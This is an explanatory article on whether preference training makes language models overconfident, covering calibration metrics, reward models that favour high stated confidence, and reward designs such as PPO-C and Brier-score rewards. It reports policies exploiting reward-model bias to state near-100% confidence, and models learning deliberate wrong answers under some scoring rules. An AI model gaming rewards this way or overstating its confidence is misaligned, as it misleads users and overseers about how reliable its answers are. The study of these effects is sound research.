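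RATE offers a way to test whether tone affects a judge's marks for correctness, since those marks are scores like any other. Researchers could have a model from another developer rewrite a set of answers as warm and then as cold, have people confirm that the claims are the same, and ask the judge to mark both versions for correctness. The average difference between the marks would measure the effect of tone.

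## Whether preference training makes models sound surer than they should

Confidence is the only feature of tone that researchers can check directly against correctness. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model can score a fluent wrong answer above an honest admission of ignorance, so preference training might worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its correctness.

### Comparing confidence with correctness

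The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in band/all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
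|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 points, usually written 0.11. Average confidence (81%) also exceeds accuracy (70%) by 11 points. This gap always equals the ECE when no band is underconfident.

### Before and after post-training

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The comparison measured the probabilities the model gave to the options A, B, C and D, not how confident its wording sounded. Post-training included supervised fine-tuning and rule-based rewards as well as human preferences.

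Preference training can make a model's answer probabilities miscalibrated even if the model can still estimate how likely its answers are to be right. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and these are their actual chances of being right. If the reward for each answer equals its chance of being right, the ideal RLHF policy with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. The model then outputs A 99% of the time. Choosing A this often is sensible, but A still has only a 70% chance of being right. The model's stated confidence in A could also still be 70%. Consistent with this, *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its answer probabilities.

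Later comparisons mostly agree with OpenAI's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models before and after post-training. The average ECE of their answer probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the prompt used the usual chat format. The ECE of their stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61 in the chat format. Both figures are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options, three of which were always wrong. The models also stated confidence levels about 18 points higher when the prompt presented an answer as their own rather than the user's.

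However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3 models, one of the families in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw it worsen. Whether calibration improves or worsens evidently depends on the questions and on how researchers measure confidence.

None of these comparisons separates preference training from the rest of post-training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, came closer by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the pre-trained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated,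 more so than the other two.

They attribute this to the training loss. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability elsewhere would lower the loss used in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, so training tends to correct the error. The DPO loss does not have this effect. This is the best evidence here that preference training itself harms calibration, but it comes from a single family of models and measures how often answers agree, not how sure they sound.

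Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, further trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Expected calibration error (ECE) started at 0.163 and fell to 0.034 with supervised fine-tuning, 0.117 with DPO and 0.135 with reinforcement learning. DPO and reinforcement learning lowered ECE partly by raising accuracy, although the paper concludes that both cause overconfidence. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration afterwards. The DPO pairs contrasted right answers with wrong ones rather than recording human preferences.

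### Reward models that favour high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the cause of overconfidence in the reward model. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers from RewardBench, with a prompt explaining the scale from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, even when the answer was the worse one in its RewardBench pair.

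Adding a numerical confidence score to the end of an answer keeps the answer's content fixed, but such scores are rare in reward models' training data. The preference for high scores may therefore be an error on unfamiliar text rather than something learned from raters. It also doesn't show that reward models favour confident wording.

Leng and colleagues then tested whether the bias affects training, and tried two corrections. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further so that it prefers high confidence scores on answers that raters chose and low scores on answers they rejected. This requires no answer key, but it treats preferred answers as correct, and answers can win more human approval without becoming more accurate.

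The other correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence line, scores the remaining answer as r̂, and compares that score with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With stated confidence s between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if its stated confidence is 90%, but 1.2 if it is 10%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%. Like corrections for length, this adjustment is meant to stop a surface feature from earning undeserved reward.

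These results are for Llama-3-8B answering directly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. The average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which is exact if no confidence band is underconfident and an upper limit otherwise.

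| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% | 0.58 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 81.6% | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama it lowered expected calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons. Accuracy rose more than confidence did, which hid the increase in confidence. Across the six tests with direct answers, the calculated average confidence rose from 94% to 95%.

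The increase was much larger when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. The reward model could then reward high numbers directly, and average confidence across the six tests reached 99.7%. A bias in a reward model may therefore have little effect until training lets the policy exploit it.

Both corrections reduced overconfidence with little change in accuracy or in scores for general conversation. Neither raised AUROC above its level before PPO, so on this test the models mostly became less confident in all their answers, without getting better at recognising their mistakes.

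### A reward for honest confidence

Another weakness of PPO-C is that its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, s. When a response's expected reward is above the running average, the policy therefore maximises its expected reward by stating 100% confidence, even if the response has only a 60% chance of beating that average. A proper scoring rule avoids this because stating the true probability gives the best average score.

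The Brier score is one such rule. It charges a penalty of (q − 1)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

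If the model states a probability q and the true probability is p, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p.

A model trained on this penalty alone can avoid it entirely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds 1 point for a correct answer. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 and a deliberate mistake gets 0, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chances.

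Some scoring rules fail in this combination. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can learn to make deliberate mistakes in practice when the reward allows it.

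Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They also tested it on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
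| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on the training task, while accuracy fell by about one point. AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On other tests, ECE was still large, at 0.21. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

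A model trained only for correctness got 37% of HotpotQA questions wrong and had an expected calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it reported 100% confidence in every answer. Its training used no human preferences, so preference training cannot be the only cause of overconfidence.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding accuracy and calibration together pulls the model in conflicting directions, so that one trades off against the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that a model that nearly always states the same few confidence levels rarely tries others, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning on a wider range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

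### Confidence and guessing in 2026

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on some easy ones. People show the same pattern. It can arise whenever confidence tracks difficulty imperfectly, even without a reward for sounding sure.

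*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) reports a narrower test, in which six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing. Five of them were no more likely to be right when they stated higher confidence. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

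Another measure is how often a model guesses when it could admit that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, reports a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

In December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score (correct minus wrong answers) was 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that its hallucination rate was roughly 57%.

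A model can have a low rate even if it knows little and its answers are unreliable. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 8. Its rate is 60% (12 of 20). Another gets 20 right and 8 wrong, and declines 72, so its rate is 10% (8 of 80). But when the second model answers, it is wrong 29% of the time, compared with 13% for the first.

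These figures do not show that preference training causes guessing, because the models also differ in their data, other training and settings. Benchmarks could also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for accuracy reward guessing. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) substantially reduced stated overconfidence by altering ten internal components, but used only instruction-tuned models. Applying the same method to checkpoints from before and after preference training could show whether the training strengthens those components.

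### Calibrated but wrong, and unsure but convincing

A model can be well calibrated and often wrong. Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death within a given margin and to state the chance of success. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of only 0.025, although its predictions had just a 53.8% chance of success on average. Even the best possible predictions would have averaged 56.8%, so its modest confidence was appropriate. On an easier task, a model that knew little could have the same low ECE by reporting low confidence. ECE therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy and AUROC.

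Stated confidence can also differ from the impression an answer gives. A model might write three paragraphs of flat assertion and add "Confidence: 60%" at the end. Even if that number were perfectly calibrated, most readers could come away feeling sure. Measured calibration can also depend on how the model states its confidence. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the post-trained Gemma 3 27B had an expected calibration error of 0.68 when it gave percentages and 0.46 when it chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high". The second figure depends on the researchers' decision to count "high" as 83% and "very high" as 100%, and readers may interpret those phrases differently.

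To measure the effect of wording, researchers could remove any numerical confidence level from the answers, ask readers how likely each answer is to be right, and calculate expected calibration error (ECE) from the readers' estimates. Comparing the results for the same model before and after preference training would test whether that training makes it sound surer than it should.
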